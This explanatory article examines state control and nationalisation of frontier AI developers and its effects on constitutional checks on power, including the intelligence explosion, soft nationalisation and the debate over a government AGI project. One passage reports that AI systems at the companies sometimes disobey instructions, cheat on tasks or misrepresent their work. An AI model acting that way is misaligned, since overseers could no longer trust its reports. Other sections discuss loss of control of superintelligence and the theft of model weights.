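# Government control of advanced AI and its effects on constitutional government

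## Who builds advanced AI and what limits a government's power

Government control of advanced AI means that a state owns, directs or closely restricts the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It ranges from rules on when a company may release a product to public ownership. This control matters for constitutional government, in which law binds even the rulers. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and AI may come to do part of that work.

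Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the few companies that build them. A single general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment, while older AI systems mostly did one job, such as recognising faces.

### The companies and what they need

The main developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All are private-sector businesses, and they replace their models quickly. In October 2026, the blogger thezvi's *AI #190* noted new frontier models from Google and Meta in a single week. By late November, OpenAI had released two more and Google another, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, in what might be the largest such sale ever, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic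 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

China's leading developers are also companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, ByteDance and Tencent. Several of them let anyone download their strongest models, which the leading American firms rarely do.

The user downloads the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without help from the company that made it. For instance, Microsoft based Microsoft-Decision-1 on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model with about nine billion weights, as thezvi pointed out. A developer that wants to keep control of a model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. It then has to guard the weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

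Producing the weights takes a great many specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Since October 2022 the United States has used this narrow supply chain to restrict China's access to the best chips, and it has changed the rules several times.

Developers install the chips in data centres, the largest of which hold hundreds of thousands of chips and draw as much electricity as a city. Frontier companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US national income, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

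According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold each year since 2010, though the figures for recent years rest largely on outsiders' estimates. Over the same period, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds each year.

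Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, but Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks the number behind the biggest advances may be only in the "double digits", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Meta has reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure a few of them from rivals. Data centres, researchers and model weights pose different problems for a government that wants control, because a data centre cannot move, while researchers can resign and a model's weights fit on a handful of drives.

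### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) use almost the same definition: "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". Brilliance in one field does not meet it, so a system that outdid every living mathematician but could not run a negotiation would fall short. (Since September 2026 the US executive branch has used "super intelligence" for all AI, which is a much looser usage.)

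An intelligence explosion is the very rapid AI progress that would follow if AI systems took over AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. Chan and colleagues examine a version in which better software alone, without new chip factories, produces advances in months or less that would otherwise take years.

Once AI systems can do research as well as an expert, a company can quickly expand its research workforce by running as many copies as its chips allow. The larger workforce then finds ways to make AI more capable and cheaper to run, which expands the workforce again. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems, one developer's existing computing power could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

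Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make. Economists express this with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if it is above 1, the pace keeps rising as long as *r* stays above 1.

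The economists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data on three subfields of AI research to make central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with values like those, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if the research were fully automated. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

That calculation assumes that nothing else limits progress, but computing power could, because AI researchers would still need it for their experiments. If those experiments have to grow in step with the size of the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. Training a large model can also take three months or more, however many researchers there are.

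By autumn 2026, AI did much of the work at the companies that build it, under human direction. Anthropic reports that its systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. These systems are unreliable, and sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produced the most debated measurement after studying Anthropic for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models, some of which exist only inside the company, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but wrote that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important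 parts of training a model. Anthropic redacted much of the underlying evidence as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check the result.

Researchers disagree widely about what comes next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. He and his fellow forecasters think that AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive that year, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Thezvi puts the odds of the first milestone a little under even. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of mass deaths or an overthrown government within six months. Most people who fear such outcomes think in years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked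 out. Should they be?* (2026). By contrast, the futurist Naam argued in September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that returns diminish, and that no acceleration was visible. METR's November finding challenges only the last of these points. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the one before, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Some critics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind doubt the METR result itself, pointing to the redactions or to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing power, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball of OpenAI.

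Some of this disagreement comes from treating separate predictions as one. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguishes three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that superintelligence would transform the world soon after it arrived. A person can believe the first and doubt the other two. Laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effect of even a superhuman system.

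### What a constitution does

Chan and colleagues count weaker checks on power among the main risks of an intelligence explosion. In most countries those checks start with the constitution, the fundamental law that creates a state's offices and sets what officeholders may do. Most countries have their constitution in a single document, but Britain's consists of statutes, court judgments and long-standing custom.

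A constitution divides power. In the United States, Congress makes the laws and approves spending. The President carries out the laws and commands the armed forces, and the courts decide disputes and can refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the Constitution. A President who wants an expensive programme therefore has to persuade Congress to pay for it, and neither the President nor Congress can convict anyone of a crime without a court. James Madison defended this design in *Federalist* No. 51 in 1788: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Parliamentary countries separate the branches less sharply, since the prime minister normally leads the majority in the legislature. They rely more on courts, elections and the opposition to limit the government's power.

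Dividing power would do little for an unpopular minority if every branch agreed to mistreat it. So constitutions also protect rights, such as free speech and a fair trial, as well as property. The US government may take private property for public use, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay the owner just compensation, whether the owner is a person or a company.

Constitutions also provide ways to remove rulers. American voters can replace a President after four years, nobody can win the office more than twice, and Congress can remove a President sooner by impeachment and trial. A British prime minister can lose office at any time if the House of Commons passes a vote of no confidence.

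Having a constitution does not guarantee limits on a government's power. China's constitution lists rights and offices much as others do, but its first article establishes the leadership of the Communist Party, and no Chinese court can strike down a national law. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency.

These are formal limits, meaning restraints on government written in law. For example, suppose a city inspector shuts a restaurant without giving the owner the hearing that the law requires. The owner sues, and a judge orders the city to let the restaurant reopen. The city obeys, even though it has the police and far more money and staff than the owner.

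A practical limit is a restraint that comes from a government's need for the cooperation of soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers. Suppose a minister tells the tax offices to audit everyone who signed a petition against him. Thousands of clerks would have to pull the files and write the letters. If most of them refuse, or just let the work pile up, the audits do not happen, regardless of whether a court would have ruled them legal.

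Practical limits on power have stopped even an armed coup. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin's government quarter and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants in the ministries refused his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down much of the city. Kapp had soldiers, and no court had ruled against him, but he could not govern without the civil service and gave up after four days.

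Formal limits on a government's power depend on practical ones more than the legal texts suggest. Judges have no troops to enforce their rulings, and Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* No. 78 that the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black pupils out of a school in Little Rock that a federal court had ordered to admit them. The pupils could attend regularly only after President Eisenhower sent the army. If the soldiers or the President had sided with the governor, the court's order would not have been enforced.

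Officials who refuse orders also depend on the law. An official is in a much stronger position to refuse an order if a court has ruled it illegal, and stronger still if the law protects her from dismissal. But refusal is not always lawful, and neither is obedience. Officials can obstruct an elected government that is acting within its powers, and soldiers have often obeyed orders they should have refused.

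This leaves three questions about advanced AI. Will states take control of the companies that build it, and should they? If a state does, what happens to the legal limits on its rulers, and to the limits that come from their need for other people's cooperation? Can several states share control instead?

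## Degrees of state control, from release rules to full ownership

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company or its assets from private to state ownership. Britain nationalised its coal industry on 1 January 1947, when a new public body, the National Coal Board, took over the mines from hundreds of private companies. The government paid the old owners, but a seizure without compensation is also nationalisation. A state could also nationalise only part of a company, for example by taking an AI developer's data centres and leaving the developer its staff and models.

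A rule on when a company may release a product, however strict, is not nationalisation, because it transfers no property to the state. The definition therefore concerns ownership and leaves largely open who decides what a company does.

### Why ownership and control come apart

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and a vote on who sits on its board, but companies often separate the two. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but casts most of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

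Governments also separate control and income from ownership. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions even though Nippon Steel owns the business, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In January 2026, the government began to require a share of the proceeds when it licensed certain sales of AI chips to China, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. The Treasury is therefore entitled to part of Nvidia's revenue from those sales without owning any of the company.

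A government can sometimes get its way with a company without any formal right to do so. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left his job in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The board rejected his offer to return, then reinstated him days later. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes President Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Trump reportedly dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang, according to Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. Mollman also writes that Nvidia acknowledged relying on senior officials' assurances that Huang posed no security risk.

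It is hard to tell how much of this was due to government pressure. In an opinion column, *The AI boom has a debt problem*, Horowitz cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials discussed using the Defense Production Act against the board. The act lets the President direct private industry. But Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% on the day Huang came back, so commercial reasons alone may have been enough for the directors.

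### Soft nationalisation

In August 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis used the term "soft nationalisation" for state control that falls between ordinary regulation and full state ownership. Companies remain privately owned, but the state gains more control over them through contracts, equity stakes, security rules, export controls and similar means.

Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy levers, most of which run from mild to intrusive. Oversight might range from regular reports to officials stationed permanently inside the company, like those the US nuclear regulator keeps at power plants. In management, the government might start with advisers and go on to appoint directors and executives, as the US government did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. To control operations, it could require approval for large training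 runs, choose which customers may buy access to a model, or ration computing power. It could also demand security clearances for researchers, restrict their foreign travel and classify their work. The financial levers range from a minority stake to the purchase of the whole company.

The two authors expected the United States to use these levers gradually, as worries about national security grew, and to nationalise outright only as a last resort. They thought American policymakers would fear losing the country's technological lead if they removed private competition. They also pointed to the size of the task, since Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion and had AI teams entangled with the rest of the business, and Nvidia was worth $3 trillion. Above all, they thought a government could get most of what it wanted for national security without taking ownership.

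One of the scenarios does end in a government takeover. In it, a biotech startup discovers in 2035 that its vaccine software makes it easy to design extraordinarily lethal viruses. The government buys all the shares, becomes the staff's employer and bans similar research elsewhere. A small company with one dangerous technology is far easier to take over than Google.

Some readers objected that the term "soft nationalisation" covered too much. Most American industries are heavily regulated, and many sell to the government, but no one calls them softly nationalised. A person who would accept inspections might oppose them if they were called soft nationalisation. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the label did not fit many of the milder levers, particularly monitoring.

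Another reader thought Cheng and Katzke had underestimated the chance of a full takeover. The reader argued that the obstacles they listed would protect a normal industry, but that a government that really believed superintelligence was coming, and feared it, would find ways round the legal and economic problems. The result would be full nationalisation or its practical equivalent. Cheng and Katzke replied that the government probably wanted only certain kinds of control, such as over weapons and cybersecurity, and that officials would take years to become so alarmed. They expected officials to try many of the levers in the meantime. That reply depends on AI progress leaving them enough time, and the objection would be much stronger if an intelligence explosion compressed those years into months.

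Since then, US policy has mostly moved in steps, as Cheng and Katzke predicted. According to Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks developers to submit their strongest models for voluntary review before release, and officials had reportedly held early talks with AI companies about buying shares. Cheng and Katzke also expected a belief in free markets to hold policymakers back, but that prediction has been less accurate. By early December the second Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies, CBS News reported, citing a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

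### Eight powers and five cases

"Control" can refer to at least eight powers. Ownership is legal title to some or all of the company, and usually brings a share of the profits. Voting rights decide who sits on the board, which hires the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions. A government that directs research can have the company build a cyberweapon even if the company would rather build tutoring software, whereas a veto over release only lets the government block releases. Access to the model weights would let officials run the model on their own computers, without the company's safeguards and perhaps without its knowledge. Control of staff covers who may work on a model and whether they may leave. Control of secrecy determines who else may know what the company has built, and can exclude legislators and judges as well as foreign spies.

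Intel, an American chipmaker, shows how little control can come with a large stake. The US government bought 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The stake's value peaked at $61 billion and was about $41 billion in late October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no seat on the board and votes with the board on most matters. The government also had influence apart from the stake, as President Trump had publicly called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before the deal.

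OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that every leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a US government fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The reports give no voting terms. Even with full voting rights, a 5% holder could rarely outvote the other shareholders, so the idea is mainly about sharing wealth.

India's government might take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer, in return for public support, according to reports cited in Kalash (2026), *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*. Neither the size of the stake nor its terms are public. The support may give the state more influence than the shares would, because a developer that relies on public computing power has good reason to keep the government happy.

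U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would go much further. It would apply to companies with over $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half the company. In an example from the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares issues another 100, halving each existing owner's stake. A company would also owe the Treasury more shares every time it issued new ones, including those it gives employees as pay, although Sanders calls the measure a one-time tax.

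The bill would give the Treasury half of every class of shares, so a founder whose special shares gave him 60% of the votes would keep 30%, and the government would have 50%. The bill would also force companies such as Google to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days.

A commission would cast the government's votes and name as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and shareholders could not sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit. The government would hold half the votes, so the other shareholders could force a tie if they all voted against the commission. But many shareholders never vote,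 so the commission would usually win. A company that underpaid the levy would also owe a penalty calculated at 60%, which would give the government a majority.

The same commission would hold half of every large AI company in the country. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but American Action Forum, which opposes the plan, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when every government director has the same goals. That doubt seems fair, because if the government directors at five companies all voted to delay a dangerous kind of model, it would be hard to tell whether they had coordinated or decided independently.

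The bill's benefits to the public as an owner are less certain. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates that paying out 5% of the fund's value each year could provide more than $1,000 for every American. No payout could require the fund to sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that he acknowledged many AI companies make no profit.

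The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz came up with the idea of a levy in shares, primarily to raise revenue, as Avi-Yonah explains in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026). Sanders has put at least as much weight on the shares' voting rights as on the revenue, telling reporters that the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no".

A centralised project is a single state-directed programme that does all or nearly all of a country's frontier AI development. It would give the state the most control, though the state might not own the companies involved. During the Manhattan Project, the US government owned the plutonium works at Hanford, but the chemical company DuPont built and ran them under contract and remained private. AI developers could work under contract for a centralised project in the same way.

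The table covers formal powers only. "Unreported" means that no terms have become public.

| Power | US stake in Intel | OpenAI's reported idea | Sanders bill | India and Sarvam AI | Centralised project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | About 10% | 5% of each leading company | 50% | Small, size unreported | From none to all |
| Share of profits | About 10% | 5% | 50% | Small, size unreported | Depends on contracts |
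| Votes on the board | No seat, votes mostly with the board | Unreported | Half the votes, and directors to match | Unreported | Not needed |
| Direction of research | None | Unreported | Through directors | Unreported | Full |
| Veto over release | None | Unreported | Through directors | Unreported | Full |
| Access to model weights | Not relevant | Unreported | No separate right | Unreported | Full |
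| Control of staff | None | Unreported | Through directors, who choose executives | Unreported | Extensive |
| Control of secrecy | None | Unreported | No power to classify, and the fund must publish its votes | Unreported | Full |

### Has nationalisation already begun?

Kalash thinks the nationalisation of AI has already begun. He argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls, public computing power and companies' dependence on government contracts, and rarely with a seizure. His examples are the US government's stake in Intel, India's plans, European funding for AI computing centres and the Gulf states' investments. He thinks governments everywhere have decided not to let their economies and armed forces depend entirely on private or foreign AI.

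Some historical cases support his view. The British government took control of coal mine operations in 1942, during the war, while the owners kept their property, and it fully nationalised the mines five years later. But in 1938 Mexico's President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated the foreign oil companies by a single decree. And many subsidised industries never come under state ownership. For example, American farmers have received federal subsidies since the 1930s and still own their farms.

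Kalash's claim is too strong under the definition of nationalisation used here. A subsidy or a contract transfers no ownership of the company, and none of the American stakes that CBS News and Mint describe is in a frontier AI developer. His evidence fits soft nationalisation much better, though it also shows a trend that could go further. Trump said in late November that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, and according to a report in early December, he was considering a stake.

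A financial crisis could speed up the move toward state ownership. In 2009 the US government rescued General Motors and ended up owning about 61% of it, although it had not set out to own a car company. AI companies have borrowed heavily, and politicians on both sides already fear another bailout. In October progressive House Democrats drafted a resolution against bailing out the industry, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, and Horowitz makes a similar case from the right. The Sanders bill would bar using the fund's money to rescue a failing company.

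A rescue does not always give the state control, however. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow a distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash or loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules or tax relief. They count the Senate's permitting bill as a covert bailout, though it contains no explicit promise of public money to AI companies. If they are right, the industry would get help without giving the government shares or votes in return.

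### Two hard cases

If a public fund acquired half of an AI company through non-voting shares, the transfer of ownership would meet the definition of partial nationalisation. The founders would still run the company as before, and officials could not order even minor changes. Kalash favours a much smaller version of this arrangement, with the state's shares held in a fund separate from its regulators.

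The state's behaviour might change more than the company's. A government that fined the company or delayed its products would reduce the value of its own fund, so Kalash worries that it would investigate less aggressively. Passive ownership may not stay passive. The US Treasury bought mostly non-voting shares in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis, and Congress then limited what those banks could pay their executives. A legislature that denies a fund voting rights can also restore them later. Doug Farrar, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, has described the government's growing stakes in the AI supply chain as a possible "point of leverage for a future president", according to the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*.

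A state that can block any AI release but owns none of the companies has not nationalised the industry. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar power over new medicines, and drug companies are still private. But the agency must apply standards that Congress wrote, and a company it turns down can go to court. If officials could block an AI model for any reason, they could demand almost anything in return for approval, such as the dismissal of an executive or an early copy of the weights. A company that had spent billions on a model would find it hard to refuse these demands.

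Even an unlimited veto over releases does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and Anthropic already has such models. In an intelligence explosion, the most important work would be AI research inside the company, which a government that controlled only releases could miss.

Control of the board would close much of that gap without the state buying any shares. *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), a policy paper from Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, proposes that the public elect or appoint just over half the directors of every frontier AI company. Shareholders would keep their shares but lose the power to run the business. This would be a very strong form of soft nationalisation, with far more control than the passive fund would have. It might also be cheaper, since the duty to pay just compensation applies most clearly when a government takes property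 outright.

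## Should the state take control? The arguments for and against

In March 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current path, Futurism reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had written in *Situational Awareness: IV. The Project* in June 2024 that a government project was inevitable, but that nobody knew whether it would be any good.

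Altman's remark is mostly about what states should do, while Aschenbrenner's main claim is about what they will do. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the other.

### The prediction of a government project

Aschenbrenner expected the United States to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would do little until AI seriously frightened them, for example by hacking critical systems on its own. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think the state had to own the companies, and he compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

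He had some historical grounds for expecting a sudden change. The US government set up a committee on uranium after Einstein's warning in 1939, but then gave the physicist Enrico Fermi just $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort to build an atomic bomb started only in December 1941.

The scare Aschenbrenner had predicted came roughly when he expected it. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at finding weaknesses in software for a general release, and offered it only to selected companies and organisations. But the government's response was much milder than Aschenbrenner had expected. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (mid-2026), soft nationalisation was already under way, but the United States was not close to formal nationalisation. In early December the leading companies were still separate and private, and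 Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny* listed nationalisation among several ideas under discussion.

Private investors have also paid for much of what Aschenbrenner expected Congress to fund. Stargate, OpenAI's private data-centre venture, alone had commitments of roughly $100 billion a year, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

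The forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true, but it is hard to judge. It has nearly come true if "some form" of project includes close cooperation between security agencies and private companies, but not if it requires the merger, the trillions and the secure site, none of which exists yet. Aschenbrenner also wrote that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether he was right, because a spy who copies an idea may leave no trace.

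Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is coming anyway, it should start early, before other countries have stolen the secrets and the weights. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar accept that inference in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), but deny that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second developer can still make money. One company might use automated research to pull far ahead, but a government could limit that lead by making the company sell the weights of somewhat weaker models to rivals. A government that wants AGI for national security can also sign contracts with several companies.

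People who want the state to take control therefore need reasons that do not depend on inevitability. They have offered four main arguments.

### Private companies and military power

1. Superintelligence would give whoever controls it decisive military power.
2. In a democracy, only the elected government should hold such power.
3. The government cannot hold it while a private company builds and keeps the most capable AI.

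To make the point vivid, Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal.

A sceptic about the military claim can argue that an army would still have to build and test any weapons a superintelligence designed, which could take years. But cyberattacks don't require factories, and according to The Cairo Review, the US National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos in 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government that waited for proof that AI could give it decisive power might also find that someone else already had that power.

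It is also fair to ask whether an elected government should hold such power. Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize the country, and that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented this for centuries. But superintelligence might let a ruler do without the generals. Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger when he compares the state with the companies. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its special powers to dismiss Altman, but he was back within five days.

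The weakest premise in the case for state control is that the government cannot hold this power unless it controls the developer. Lockheed Martin is private, yet few people fear that it will start a war with its fighter jets. Supporters reply that AI is different because the developer keeps the finished product and can use it. The companies that make parts for nuclear weapons, by contrast, never possess a complete weapon.

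A dispute in early 2026 gave both sides evidence. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected. Supporters of state control saw a supplier trying to overrule an elected government on lawful uses of the government's own equipment. Opponents thought the dispute showed the value of a developer that can refuse, since a state agency could hardly have done so.

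The argument makes a good case for government custody, or at least close supervision, of the most dangerous models, but it does not show that the government has to own the companies.

### Foreign spies and the model weights

1. Foreign governments, above all China's, will try to steal the weights of the most capable AI.
2. Private companies cannot stop them.
3. A state project could.

The most detailed evidence comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers, and visited a data centre with former special forces operators. One operator said that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of the centre, which was worth about $2 billion. The centre's security lead thought repairs would take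 at least six months.

A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws that together would have let someone copy some of the company's most valuable secrets. Staff had reported both, but the company did not address them for months. The two authors conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American developer.

Hardly anyone doubts that China will try to steal model weights, but some question whether theft would matter much, since Chinese companies already build strong models of their own. Aschenbrenner replies that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, and that stealing the weights would erase that lead at once.

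The claim that private companies cannot protect themselves is less well supported. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and redactions hide many of the details. More importantly, the interviews show how companies behave when they face little penalty for bad security. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company expected a minor government penalty at most. Heavier penalties could improve security while leaving the companies in private hands.

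Supporters of state control reply that some protections need the state's powers, such as deep background checks, surveillance of staff and knowledge of foreign agents. But Harris and Harris think an executive order could let private companies hire and dismiss people based on government-certified checks. They also want the National Security Agency to work with all the leading developers, whether or not a national project goes ahead.

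A state project might not keep its secrets either. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos. An AGI project would also have to recruit from much the same pool as the companies. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half the researchers at the leading companies were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. The project could exclude them and lose a great deal of talent, or include them and accept much of the risk.

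Officials can also misjudge risks. Truthdig's *The CEO and the Spy* uses the allegations about Nvidia's Jensen Huang to warn against leaving AI to private companies. But it also reports that the administration let him join talks with China after learning of the intelligence agencies' suspicions. If those suspicions were right, the government was partly at fault.

The best reply is that a new project could build secure data centres from scratch. Several teams looked for a way to bring existing data centres up to the necessary standard and tentatively concluded that it could not be done. However, a private company could also build a new data centre if the government made it worthwhile.

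Harris and Harris do not want the government to run the laboratory. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some in government, thought it would run it badly. In their version of a national project, private companies do the research, and a government department, probably the Department of Energy, supervises security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Private investors would still pay for most of the work. The largest cloud companies were expecting to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending.

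### Time to make superintelligence safe

1. Developers will need extra time for safety work just before AI surpasses people.
2. Competing companies cannot take that time, because any company that pauses falls behind.
3. A single state project could take it, because it would have no domestic rival.

This argument supports only a centralised project. If the government owned five competing developers and left them to compete, they would still be racing.

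The value of extra time depends partly on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. Harris and Harris discussed this with 12 current and former researchers at leading companies, whose estimates typically fell between 10% and 80%. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk below 10%. Twelve people are not a representative sample, but even a risk of a few percent would justify a delay of several months if the delay greatly reduced that risk.

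Competition does not always make companies careless. A developer has a commercial reason to look for flaws in its rivals' systems, and may publish safety research to look more responsible than they do. A regulator could also order all the companies to pause at once, so that none of them fell behind. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Someone might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months, when safety tests were ambiguous and there was a new report that China had stolen the weights. He is not confident that a government project would handle this well either.

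A state project with no domestic rival would still have a foreign one. If Congress funded the project to beat China, its director would have trouble justifying a decision to stop. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to building one, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb about ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

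Supporters can reply that a project with all of the West's chips would have a longer lead over China and could use some of it to pause. A state project might also be slow, which some people who fear superintelligence would see as an advantage.

### Public ownership of the wealth

1. Advanced AI will produce a large share of future wealth.
2. The public has a fair claim to much of that wealth.
3. The public will get its share only if it owns the companies, or a large part of them.

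Senator Bernie Sanders relies on this argument when he proposes that the public own half of each large AI company. Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) also favour public ownership, but they doubt that the companies will make lasting profits. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), they pointed out that models lose their value within months and that free competitors are only a few months behind. They proposed that if OpenAI and Anthropic failed, the government should turn their research into national laboratories and run their data centres like water or electricity utilities.

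Schneier and Sanders want public ownership because AI may be useful to society without being profitable for investors. That condition is far from being met, since Head Topics put Anthropic's value at $1.6 trillion in early December.

The public's claim to the wealth from AI is usually based on what the public has contributed. In the newspaper column *Why we need a TVA for AI*, the business professor Kim Sung-jae points to publicly funded research, electricity infrastructure and tax incentives. The TVA is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to take over government factories and lease a government dam at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down, and the TVA later kept the region's hydroelectric power in public hands.

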